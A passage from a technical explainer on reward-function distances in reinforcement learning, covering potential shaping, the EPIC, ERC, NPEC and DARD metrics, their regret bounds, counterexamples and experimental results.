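A smaller change in the odds may do no harm. If a leads to s₁ with probability q, then a is worth 2q under R₁ and 2(1 − q) under R₂, and a is the better choice under both as long as q is between 0.25 and 0.75. Just above 0.75, a robot optimising R₂ switches to b, and the relative regret jumps from 0 to 1.

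Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for any transition probabilities, but only if the discount stays the same. Suppose a designer shapes the flat's rewards for γ = 0.9 with a potential of 100 in the kitchen and 0 on the dock. The rewards become 0 for staying on the dock, 89 for leaving it, −8 for cleaning and −101 for leaving the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, going to the kitchen and cleaning forever still returns 89 − 8 × 9 = 17. If someone later changes the discount to 0.99 without redoing the shaping, the same plan returns 89 − 8 × 99 = −703, so a robot optimising these rewards never leaves the dock. Under the original rewards, the plan would return 197 with the new discount.

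### What stays the same in every environment

Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping is the only term a designer can add to a reward function and be sure that the best policies stay the same, unless the designer knows more about the rewards or the environment. Jenner and colleagues proved that this is still true when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

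These results are about additions that are safe for every reward function. Two particular reward functions can have the same best policies in every environment for other reasons. Suppose a robot can always stand still for a reward of 0, smash a plate for −1 or smash a vase for −5. Swapping the two penalties is neither scaling nor shaping, but standing still is best in every environment before and after the swap. The swap does change the full ranking of policies in every environment, since always smashing plates was better than always smashing vases before the swap and is worse after it.

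Two reward functions can rank all policies alike in every environment even if they differ by more than scaling and shaping. In Skalse's example, R₁ gives a reward of 1 if the robot takes action a₁ in state s₁ and stays there, and 0.5 if it takes a₁ in s₁ and moves to s₂. R₂ swaps these two rewards, and both functions give 0 for everything else.

In any given environment, taking a₁ in s₁ earns one fixed average reward under R₁ and another under R₂. If the robot always stays, for example, these averages are 1 and 0.5. Both are positive unless a₁ never leads to s₁ or s₂, in which case both are zero. No other action earns anything, so a policy's return is this average multiplied by the discounted number of times it takes a₁ in s₁. Both reward functions therefore rank policies by that number.

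Scaling and shaping can't turn R₁ into R₂. The reward for staying in s₂ is 0 under both functions, so the potential of s₂ must be zero. The reward for moving from s₂ to s₁ is also 0 under both, so the potential of s₁ must be zero too. That leaves only scaling, and no single factor turns both 1 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 1.

The changed-odds example also swaps two rewards, but there the robot can compare a with action b, which has a reward of 0.5. In Skalse's example the only alternative to a₁ is a reward of zero, so the exact size of a positive average never matters. Skalse does find a stronger condition, which two reward functions meet exactly when they differ only by scaling and shaping. They must agree on every comparison between lotteries over whole histories from the same starting state, including lotteries that no policy could produce in any environment. The thesis leaves open the exact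 condition for two reward functions to rank all policies alike in every environment.

The designer's choice among these meanings determines how much of a goal they can discard when compressing it. If the robot will stay in one well-understood environment, they can discard everything that scaling, shaping and redistribution can change. If the odds might change, it is no longer safe to discard what redistribution can change, so in the flat they can drop only two of the eight dimensions instead of six. Of the distances in the following sections, EPIC ignores scaling and shaping, while STARC also ignores redistribution, so computing it requires the odds.

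### Equivalent goals can train differently

Most robots have to learn the best policy, and two reward functions that rank policies the same way can still have very different effects on a learner with limited time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a program to cross a 25 × 25 grid using Q-learning, in which the program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. They shaped the rewards with the best achievable return from each state, as in the table for the flat, so that every best action earned 0 and every other action earned less. The program soon learned the route when the Q-values started at 0.01, but when they started at −1 or 1, it hadn't settled on a route after 100,000 steps.

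The next experiment used a potential based on distance to the goal, plus a constant, which doesn't change any preferences. In the version that gave a reward only at the goal, the program learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting Q-values.

The starting values matter because shaping has the same effect on a program that learns Q-values as changing its initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that such a program makes the same updates with shaping rewards as it would with the original rewards and initial Q-values based on the potential.

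Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested shaping in 160 runs with PPO, on small grids where the program could see only the squares near it. In one task, the program had to find a gap in a strip of lava. With a shaping potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in the lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

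This potential was negative everywhere except at the goal and in the lava, where it had to be zero because the episode ended there. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The discounted bonuses totalled the same over a whole episode either way, so dying was never the best policy, but a program that has only begun to learn responds to the rewards of single steps.

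A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised the average success rate over training in the lava task from 0.56 to 0.84. In another task, with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with this potential never learned to reach the goal, although all 10 runs without shaping learned to reach it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that the program received at every step, even when it stood still. They shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

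The failures with potential shaping came from the learning process. They don't show that the shaped reward functions expressed different goals, because a perfect optimiser would have found the same policies as without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that rewarded moving closer to the goal but didn't penalise moving away. An agent could then earn about as much by stepping back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal, and none of the 20 runs learned the task. This bonus can change which policy is best, so even a perfect optimiser might go wrong. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

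A distance meant to measure what a compressed goal loses should therefore be zero between shaped versions of the same reward. The designer can add shaping later if it helps with training. The choice of version matters when the training budget is small or when mistakes during training cause real damage. It also matters when training cuts episodes short, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not be close to zero. The lava task limited episodes to 324 steps with γ = 0.99, which left about 4% of the final potential.

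Scaling can matter even after training if the agent chooses partly at random. Suppose a robot picks each errand with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With values of 10 for watering the plants and 7 and 0 for the other errands, it waters the plants 95% of the time and earns 9.9 on average. Dividing the values by 10 doesn't change the robot's preferences, but the robot now waters the plants only 47% of the time and earns an average of 7.2 on the original scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) considers two standard models of agents like this, whose behaviour depends on scale but not on shaping or redistribution. For such an agent, the designer also has to store the scale of the rewards, which takes one extra number.

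## EPIC: comparing rewards without knowing the environment

A designer can compare two goals without knowing how the environment works by removing any potential shaping from both reward functions and then correlating what is left. Gleave and colleagues call the resulting distance EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To compute it, the designer needs the two reward functions, the discount and a choice of which transitions to compare. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, because the robot may later work in an environment where they are different.

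### Removing the shaping

Canonicalisation maps every shaped version of a reward function to a single representative, its canonical form. The designer first chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, for example by making all of them equally likely. Let M(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in state s, when the action and the next state are drawn independently from these distributions, and let M̄ be the average of M(s) over all states. The canonical form is

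C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄.

Raising the potential of s lowers both M(s) and the reward for every step from s by the same amount, so subtracting M(s) cancels the change. Raising the potential of s' by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving there and lowers M(s') by 1, so adding γM(s') cancels that change. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

To check this in full, write Φ̄ for the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to M(s), and γΦ̄ − Φ̄ to M̄. The canonical form therefore changes by

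[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s')] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄] = 0.

The three correction terms are themselves a potential shaping, so the canonical form ranks policies exactly as the original does in every environment.

The table applies this to the two-room flat, with γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely. The shaped version uses the potentials from the last section, 17 for the dock and 20 for the kitchen.

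| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on dock | 0 | −1.7 | 0.025 |
| Leave dock | −1 | 0 | −0.525 |
| Clean kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1.975 |
| Leave kitchen | −1 | −5.7 | −1.475 |
| Stay on dock, arrive in kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Leave dock, arrive on dock | 0 | −1.7 | 0.025 |
| Stay in kitchen, arrive on dock | 0 | −4.7 | −0.475 |
| Leave kitchen, arrive in kitchen | 0 | −2 | −0.025 |

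For the original reward, M is −0.25 for the dock and 0.25 for the kitchen, and M̄ is 0, so cleaning gets 2 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.975. For the shaped version, M is −0.6 for the dock and −3.1 for the kitchen, and M̄ is −1.85, so cleaning gets 0 − 0.9 × 3.1 + 3.1 + 0.9 × 1.85, which is also 1.975.

The last four transitions can't happen in the flat, but EPIC includes them because they might be possible in another environment. Later distances handle such transitions differently.

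Large environments have too many transitions to average over them all, so Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples. They typically use 32,768 transitions to compare and 32,768 state-action pairs for the averages, which takes about a billion reward evaluations. With 4,096 of each, they made 25 comparisons on a simple task in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same comparisons would have taken over four hours.

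### From correlation to distance

The second step compares the two canonical forms over a coverage distribution, which determines how much weight each transition gets. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This formula is the Pearson distance. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change D. D is 0 when the canonical forms are perfectly correlated, 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

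D is also half the straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1, made by shifting and rescaling each canonical form to have an average of 0 and a mean square of 1. The average of their product is ρ, so the mean squared difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 4D². D obeys the triangle inequality because straight-line distances do. If θ is the angle between the vectors, then ρ = cos θ and D = sin(θ/2).

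Suppose the household robot uses the compressed goal that ignores the battery and keeps only "2 for each step of cleaning". With all eight transitions weighted equally, the canonical forms of the compressed goal and the true reward function have a correlation of about 0.89. The EPIC distance is 0.24, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees between the canonical forms.

Gleave and colleagues computed a distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards that have the same best policy on a dry floor but different ones on a slippery floor. Two other rewards on the same grid, Sparse and Dense, look quite different, but the distance between them was 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse.

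If rewards depend only on the current state, M(s) is just R(s), and the canonical form simplifies to γ(R(s') − M̄). EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the raw rewards of the states reached. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score programs that predict how close an agent is to its goal.

### Two other ways to ignore shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. One is episode return correlation (ERC), the distance described in the second section, which correlates the total returns of sampled episodes. If every episode starts in the same state and runs long enough, shaping changes every return by the same constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

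ERC fails when the starting state varies, because shaping can then change the distance without changing any preference between policies. Suppose the household robot starts half its episodes on the dock and half in the kitchen. If a designer shapes two reward functions with a potential of 1,000 in the kitchen, both returns fall by 1,000 whenever the robot starts there. That drop is much larger than any other difference between episodes, so the correlation is close to 1 and the distance close to 0, however much the goals disagree. If the designer uses −1,000 for one of the reward functions instead, the distance is close to 1.

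The other alternative, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches all the scaled and shaped versions of goal A for the one closest to goal B. If the search could also rescale B, it could shrink both goals almost to zero and make any two goals look alike. So NPEC leaves B as it is and divides the distance it finds by B's distance from the nearest shaped version of the zero reward.

This makes the distance depend on which goal comes first. In Gleave and colleagues' example, there are two states and no discounting, and the comparison covers only steps that start and end in the same state. Goal A gives a reward of 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while goal B gives 1 in both. The distance is 0.5 from A to B and 1 from B to A, so NPEC is not a pseudometric.

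The search is also unreliable. In large environments it uses gradient descent, which may stop before it finds the nearest version, and then the ratio can be too high or too low. On two simulated walking robots, the estimates often exceeded 1, although the true NPEC distance cannot. In a simpler task, where a mass moves along a line towards a target, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between two equivalent rewards, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56.

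ERC had one advantage over EPIC. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, whereas ERC gave smaller distances when the running and backflipping rewards both rewarded movement in the same direction.

### The regret bound and the coverage constant

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from fully optimising a compressed goal. If R is the true reward function and D is its distance from the compressed one, the regret from using the compressed goal's best policy is at most

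16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square reward over the coverage distribution. K is large enough that, at every time step, each goal's best policy makes every transition at most K times as probable as the coverage distribution does.

The proof has three steps:

- Suppose two reward functions differ by e on average over the coverage distribution. A policy may visit the worst errors up to K times as often, so its expected error at any step is at most Ke. The proof for the largest error in the second section then gives a regret of at most 2Ke/(1 − γ).
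- Rescale both canonical forms to length 1. Their root-mean-square difference is 2D, and their average absolute difference can't be larger. Substituting 2D for e gives 4KD/(1 − γ).
- This bound is in rescaled units. To return to the original units, multiply by the length of the true reward function's canonical form. That form is a sum of four terms, each no longer than ‖R‖₂, so its length is at most 4‖R‖₂. This gives the factor of 16.

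A tiny average error can ruin a robot's behaviour when K is large. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, an optimiser picks the overvalued outcome X every time, which is 1,000 times as often as X appears under uniform coverage, so K is 1,000. Multiplying the average error of about 0.001 by K gives the full error of 1.01.

Broad coverage can loosen the bound, because spreading the weight over more transitions leaves less for the ones the robot makes. Under uniform coverage, K can be as large as |S|²|A|, the number of entries in the reward table. That is 8 for the two-room flat and about 5.5 trillion for the robot that tracks twenty facts. Even in the two-room flat, the bound for the goal that ignores the battery is about 263, nearly ten times the value range of 27, although the actual loss from optimising that goal is zero.

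Concentrating coverage on the transitions that the two best policies make would lower K, but a designer who already knew those policies would have little use for the distance. If the coverage leaves out any transition that either policy makes, no finite K is large enough, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones.

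This advice is harder to follow because, as Skalse and colleagues note, EPIC equals half the distance between the rescaled canonical forms only if the coverage distribution is the same one used to compute the averages M. The state, action and next state must then be drawn independently, which includes impossible transitions. The proof of the regret bound relies on this condition, so it doesn't directly apply to transitions collected by running a policy.

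Continuous environments need another version of the theorem. A policy may follow a single path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, so two reward functions could differ greatly on that path without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards change smoothly. The resulting bound has an extra term that grows as the coverage distribution gets further from the transitions the policies make.

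### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts how well training will go in PointMaze, the task from the second section in which a point travels round a wall to a target. They learned four reward functions from data generated with the true one. One was a regression model trained on the true reward values, and another was a preference model trained on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. One AIRL model scored states alone, and the other scored states and actions.

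They then trained new policies on each reward function in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy trained in the original maze would run straight into it. They computed the distances using three kinds of coverage: a policy acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. The returns in the table are true returns, averaged over nine training runs.

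| Reward function | Distance × 1,000, random | Distance × 1,000, expert | Distance × 1,000, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
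| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on the two learned rewards with distances of 0.1 or less were about as good as those trained on the true reward, even in the unseen maze. Policies trained on the two with distances above 0.4 were poor in both mazes. Four reward functions are too few to show how regret varies between these extremes, but the researchers also found that distance and regret fell together as each reward function was being learned.

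For the four learned rewards, changing the coverage distribution altered each EPIC distance by less than a factor of two and did not change their ranking. NPEC and ERC distances were less stable. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert coverage it was only twice as large. The same ratio for ERC fell from 22 to 1.5.

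Mirage, which adds a large reward near one out-of-the-way spot, shows the limits of this stability. Under random coverage its distance was 17 thousandths, the smallest of any imperfect reward in the table, although training on it produced one of the worst policies. The random policy seldom reached the spot, so the estimate depended on a few chance visits and had a 95% interval from 3.5 to 35 thousandths. The expert almost never went there, so under expert coverage Mirage's distance was the same as the true reward's distance from itself. The mixture did reach the spot, because the expert's actions got it past the wall and the random ones took it off the direct route, and under that coverage Mirage's distance was 397 thousandths.

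Random exploration won't reach every rare error in a larger environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats a reward model as a black box, including training a policy, can reveal errors only on the transitions it visits. When they confined a random policy to a small square away from the target, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705 and Mirage's fell to 0.03. An EPIC distance therefore means little without a description of the transitions it covers.

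Missing data can also stop the canonical form from removing all shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 pairs of a starting and a next state. An agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. If a designer has rewards only for those transitions, M(s) has to be an average over the few next states seen from s. Shaping then leaves a residue that depends on the average potential of the neighbouring squares. This residue varies between transitions, so unlike a constant, it can change the correlation and give two equivalent goals a nonzero distance.

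Two recent studies disagree on how well EPIC works in practice. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested reward models that judge a robot's progress from images. Fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment, and policies trained on them learned faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, and found almost no relation between its distance from a reference reward and the trained policy's score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on simulated moving bodies. That study used only 1,024 transitions for coverage, taken from a competent policy, much like the expert coverage that missed Mirage. But a reward function can differ from the reference and still train a good policy, so better coverage might not have produced a strong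 relation.

All these comparisons need a known reference reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends using distances to test reward models on datasets that contain the true rewards. When no reference is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and looking for clusters, since several methods are more likely to agree on the right answer. But models trained on the same human judgements could also agree on the same mistake.

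### A small distance between opposite goals

Even with complete coverage and exact arithmetic, two reward functions can be almost identical by EPIC and have opposite optimal policies. Suppose a robot has two states, heads and tails, and two actions, and a fair coin decides the next state whatever the robot does. R₁ and R₂ both give 100 for arriving in heads and −100 for arriving in tails. R₁ also gives 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, while R₂ gives −1 for action 1 and 1 for action 2.

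With all eight transitions equally likely, the average reward from each state is zero under both functions, so each is already in canonical form. The average product of R₁ and R₂ is 100² − 1 = 9,999, and the mean square of each is 10,001. The EPIC distance is therefore

√((1 − 9,999/10,001)/2) = √(1/10,001) ≈ 0.01.

But the coin flips average out to zero under every policy, so only the rewards for the actions affect the ranking. With γ = 0.9, always taking action 1 returns 10 under R₁ and −10 under R₂, while always taking action 2 returns −10 under R₁ and 10 under R₂. R₁ and R₂ rank all policies in opposite orders. If R₁ is the true goal, a robot that optimises R₂ loses 20, the whole value range.

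The regret bound still holds. If a coin flip also decides the starting state, K is 2 and the bound is 16 × 2 × 100 × 0.01/0.1 = 320. Raising the stakes of the coin flip from 100 to 10,000 leaves the loss at 20 out of a possible 20. It shrinks the distance to 0.0001 but makes ‖R₁‖₂ a hundred times larger, so the bound is also unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a designer can construct such a pair in any environment. They start with a reward function that ranks some policies differently, and its negative, which reverses every preference. They multiply both by a tiny positive number, which changes neither ranking. Then they add a large next-state redistribution to both, in the same direction, until each has its original length again. Redistribution doesn't change the rankings either, so the relative regret is still 1. But this shared part now makes up almost the whole length of each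 reward, so the designer can make the distance between them arbitrarily small.

In the coin-flip example, the rewards for the actions are the tiny part, and the rewards for heads and tails are the redistribution. If the outcome of every action is certain, rewards for impossible transitions can serve as the redistribution instead.

Therefore, no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance can bound the loss as a share of the value range, so EPIC is not sound in Skalse and colleagues' sense. They extend the regret bound from best policies to every pair of policies, but the extended bound is also proportional to the length of the true reward function. They argue that regret should not be judged against this length, because it can be very large even when the robot's choices affect very little. A designer who learns that the regret is at most 320 can't tell whether 320 is a small part of the value range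 or larger than the whole range.

EPIC's defenders can reply that it is meant for unknown dynamics, where the coin may not be fair. Suppose action 1 leads to heads with probability h₁ and action 2 with probability h₂, whatever the current state. Action 1 then earns 200(h₁ − h₂) + 2 more than action 2 under R₁, and 200(h₁ − h₂) − 2 more under R₂. The two goals have different best actions only if h₁ and h₂ are less than one percentage point apart. If action 1 always leads to heads and action 2 to tails, all policies rank the same under both goals. A distance of 0.01 is reasonable for two goals that conflict in so few environments.

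This defence doesn't help a designer who knows the coin is fair. That designer should first average each reward over the coin flip, which leaves only the 1 and −1 for the actions and gives an EPIC distance of 1.

Pairs this extreme may be rare in practice. In the random environments described in the second section, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC and regret. This was higher than the correlation for the rescaled L2 distance but lower than that for the STARC distance, which, unlike EPIC, uses the transition probabilities.

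### A large distance between goals that never conflict

EPIC can also exaggerate a difference. Gleave and colleagues accept that their distance puts no lower limit on regret, and argue that no distance could do so in every environment. Suppose the next state is random whatever the robot does, and rewards depend only on states. All policies then have the same expected return, so nothing is lost by optimising the wrong goal, however far it is from the right one. (If rewards also depend on actions, as in the coin-flip example, the choice of policy can still matter.)

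This argument concerns environments where a real difference between goals doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that a large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a loss in even one environment. Their counterexample is the pair of reward functions from the last section that swap rewards of 1 and 0.5 yet rank all policies alike in every environment. The pair has a positive EPIC distance because the two functions differ by more than scaling and shaping.

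With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, that distance is about 0.36. EPIC therefore places these two goals, which never conflict, further apart than Path and Cliff, and 36 times as far apart as the opposite goals in the coin-flip example. The transition probabilities are unknown, but that doesn't justify this result, because no probabilities would make the two goals disagree. A distance that corrected the problem would have to be zero for every pair of this kind, and the exact condition that identifies such pairs is still unknown.

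## DARD and later distances that avoid impossible transitions

EPIC pairs states at random, so computing an EPIC distance requires rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as getting from the front door to the bedroom in a single step. This causes no trouble when the reward function is a formula. But if a neural network learned its rewards from real data, that data contained no such jumps, and the network's output for one could be anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to avoid most of these transitions.

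### How DARD removes shaping

DARD also removes potential shaping from both reward functions and then takes the Pearson distance between the results. It differs from EPIC in which transitions it averages over. For a transition from s to s', let S' be a state that the robot could have reached from s, and S'' a state that it could reach next from s'. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

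where E is an average over random actions and the states they lead to. In the last term, A is the action that leads from s' to S''.

| Term | Transitions in EPIC | Transitions in DARD |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | The one being compared | The one being compared |
| Average reward from s', added | From s' to any state | From s' to states that can follow it |
| Average reward from s, subtracted | From s to any state | From s to states that can follow it |
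| Final average, subtracted | From any state to any state | From states that can follow s to states that can follow s' |

The final average is the only one in DARD that can still include impossible transitions. S'' can follow s', but the formula uses the reward for reaching S'' from S', which may be a different state.

DARD needs the term for transitions from S' to S'' to cancel the last of the shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward being compared. The average rewards from s' and s cancel that but leave the average of γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'). In EPIC this remainder is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation. In DARD it depends on s and s', and only a reward for going from S' to S'' contains the potentials needed to remove it.

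The impossible transitions that remain are at least short. If a robot moves at most one metre per step, S' is within one metre of s and S'' is within two, so DARD never uses the reward for a jump of more than three metres, whereas EPIC may use the reward for a jump across the whole house.

The shaping cancels even if the model of the environment is wrong, so an error in the model can't create a distance between two reward functions that differ only by shaping and scale.

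### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting other balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. For each environment they built several versions of the true reward:

- The shaped version adds a potential based on the distance to the goal.
- The noisy version is the same as the shaped one on possible transitions but gives random values on impossible ones.
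- The regression version is a neural network trained to reproduce the shaped reward on transitions from the environment.
- The shuffled regression version is a similar network trained on transitions with randomly swapped actions and next states, so it has seen impossible ones.
- The preference version is a network trained on comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

They then trained a policy on each version and measured its true return. The table gives distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and computed on transitions from a policy that acts at random. All figures are averages over five runs of the whole procedure.

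| Reward function | Balls, DARD | Balls, EPIC | Balls, return | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

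In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trained policies as good as those from the shaped reward it imitates, but its EPIC distance was 690. Correlating the raw rewards without removing any shaping gave 642, so EPIC's correction for shaping made the result worse. The EPIC distance fell to 14.4 for the shuffled regression reward, whose network had seen impossible transitions during training. This confirms that the regression reward's large distance came from impossible transitions its network had not been trained on.

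The researchers deliberately caused part of this failure by giving the Bouncing Balls networks hand-made inputs, including squared distances between successive positions, that made the networks especially unreliable on impossible jumps. In Reacher, the networks received only the states and the action, and EPIC's error was smaller.

The Reacher experiment also tests whether the distances distinguish a good learned reward from a bad one. Policies trained on the preference reward earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression reward, yet EPIC placed the preference reward closer to the true reward. The gap between the two EPIC distances is only about one and a half times its standard error, so another set of runs might reverse it. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with a gap nearly five times its standard error.

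Even so, a DARD distance doesn't directly show how much return is lost. A distance of 63.5 in Reacher accompanied a 60% drop in return, while 110 in Bouncing Balls accompanied no drop compared with training on the true reward.

Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random reward functions for Reacher by varying the weights on distance from the target, size of movement and reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Some of the exceptions were rewards close to the true one that gave the arm too little guidance to learn from, so their low returns came from failed training rather than a flawed goal.

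### Learned models of the environment

A designer who can't write down the transition probabilities can train another network to predict the next state. In Bouncing Balls, this changed the DARD distances by at most 0.002. DARD uses only one-step predictions, so errors don't build up as they would over a long simulation.

The learned model did worse in Reacher when the transitions came from an expert. The regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143, and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the arm close to the target, where a tiny movement can decide whether the arm earns the bonus for touching the target. The model overestimated these movements, so it predicted too many states clearly out of range, where the learned rewards were more accurate.

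Rare events can cause a more serious error of this kind. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model trained on so few collisions that it never predicts one. If two reward functions differ only in how they score collisions, DARD may treat them as equivalent unless the transitions compared include some collisions.

### Smooth rewards and short steps

DARD works badly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. Suppose a point is one metre from a target, moves one centimetre per step and gets a reward equal to minus its distance. Whatever it does next, its reward is between about −0.99 and −1.01. DARD subtracts averages over neighbouring transitions, which leaves differences of about 0.01. An error of 0.02 in a network's learned reward is small by most standards, but it is larger than the differences DARD compares.

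Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, a maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC. A reward learned by regression had DARD distances of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, compared with EPIC distances of 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. However, in the original maze, the policy trained on the regression reward earned −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the policy trained on the true reward, so a larger distance than EPIC's may have been partly justified.

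EPIC had an advantage in this maze because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. The learned networks tended to ignore it too, so impossible next states did little harm. In Reacher, by contrast, the researchers had lengthened the steps and added the bonus for touching the target so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls DARD the more predictive of the two distances, but these tests support that only for environments with such differences.

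Unlike with EPIC, a designer also has to compute the distance again if the robot moves to a house with different doors.

### The transformed reward can change the ranking

Wulfe and colleagues proved that DARD is a pseudometric but gave no bound on regret. EPIC's bound relies on a canonical form that differs from the original reward only by shaping. Skalse and colleagues point out that this isn't true of DARD, because its final average depends on s and s' together, whereas shaping can only add a function of s' and subtract a function of s. Applying DARD's transformation a second time may also change the result.

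They leave open whether the transformed reward can rank policies differently from the original, but a calculation for the two-room flat shows that it can. The table uses γ = 0.9, equally likely actions and zero reward for impossible transitions.

| Transition | Original reward | DARD's transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on dock | 0 | 0.275 |
| Leave dock | −1 | −0.275 |
| Clean kitchen | 2 | 1.725 |
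| Leave kitchen | −1 | −1.725 |

For cleaning, the average reward from the kitchen is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The final average is 0.25 because it covers two possible transitions, worth 2 and −1, and two impossible ones, each worth 0. The transformed reward is therefore 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.725.

Suppose the robot goes to the kitchen to clean with probability 0.4 and shuttles between the rooms with probability 0.6. Under the original reward, this mixture returns 0.8, while never leaving the dock returns 0. Under the transformed reward, the ranking reverses: the mixture returns about 0.3, while never leaving the dock returns 2.75. A proof like EPIC's can't work for DARD because it needs the transformation to preserve the ranking.

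### Large distances between harmless differences

Skalse and colleagues also show that DARD can assign a positive distance to goals that never conflict. In their example, a robot cycles through three states in a fixed order, whichever of two actions it takes. The reward functions R₁ and R₂ both give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, R₁ gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, while R₂ does the reverse. Every policy returns 0 under both, so every policy is optimal under both. With equal weight on all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, the DARD distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

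This result depends on including impossible transitions in the comparison. If the designer compares only the six possible ones, the transformed rewards are all zero, so their correlation is undefined. DARD's defenders could reply that Wulfe and colleagues took their transitions from the environment, so their experiments avoided this problem.

Even when the designer compares rewards only on possible transitions, DARD's final average can include impossible ones. Suppose a learned copy of the flat's reward is right on all four possible transitions but gives −100 for an impossible one, staying in the kitchen and arriving on the dock. The copy ranks every policy correctly, but its DARD distance from the original is 0.87 when the designer compares them on only the four possible transitions.

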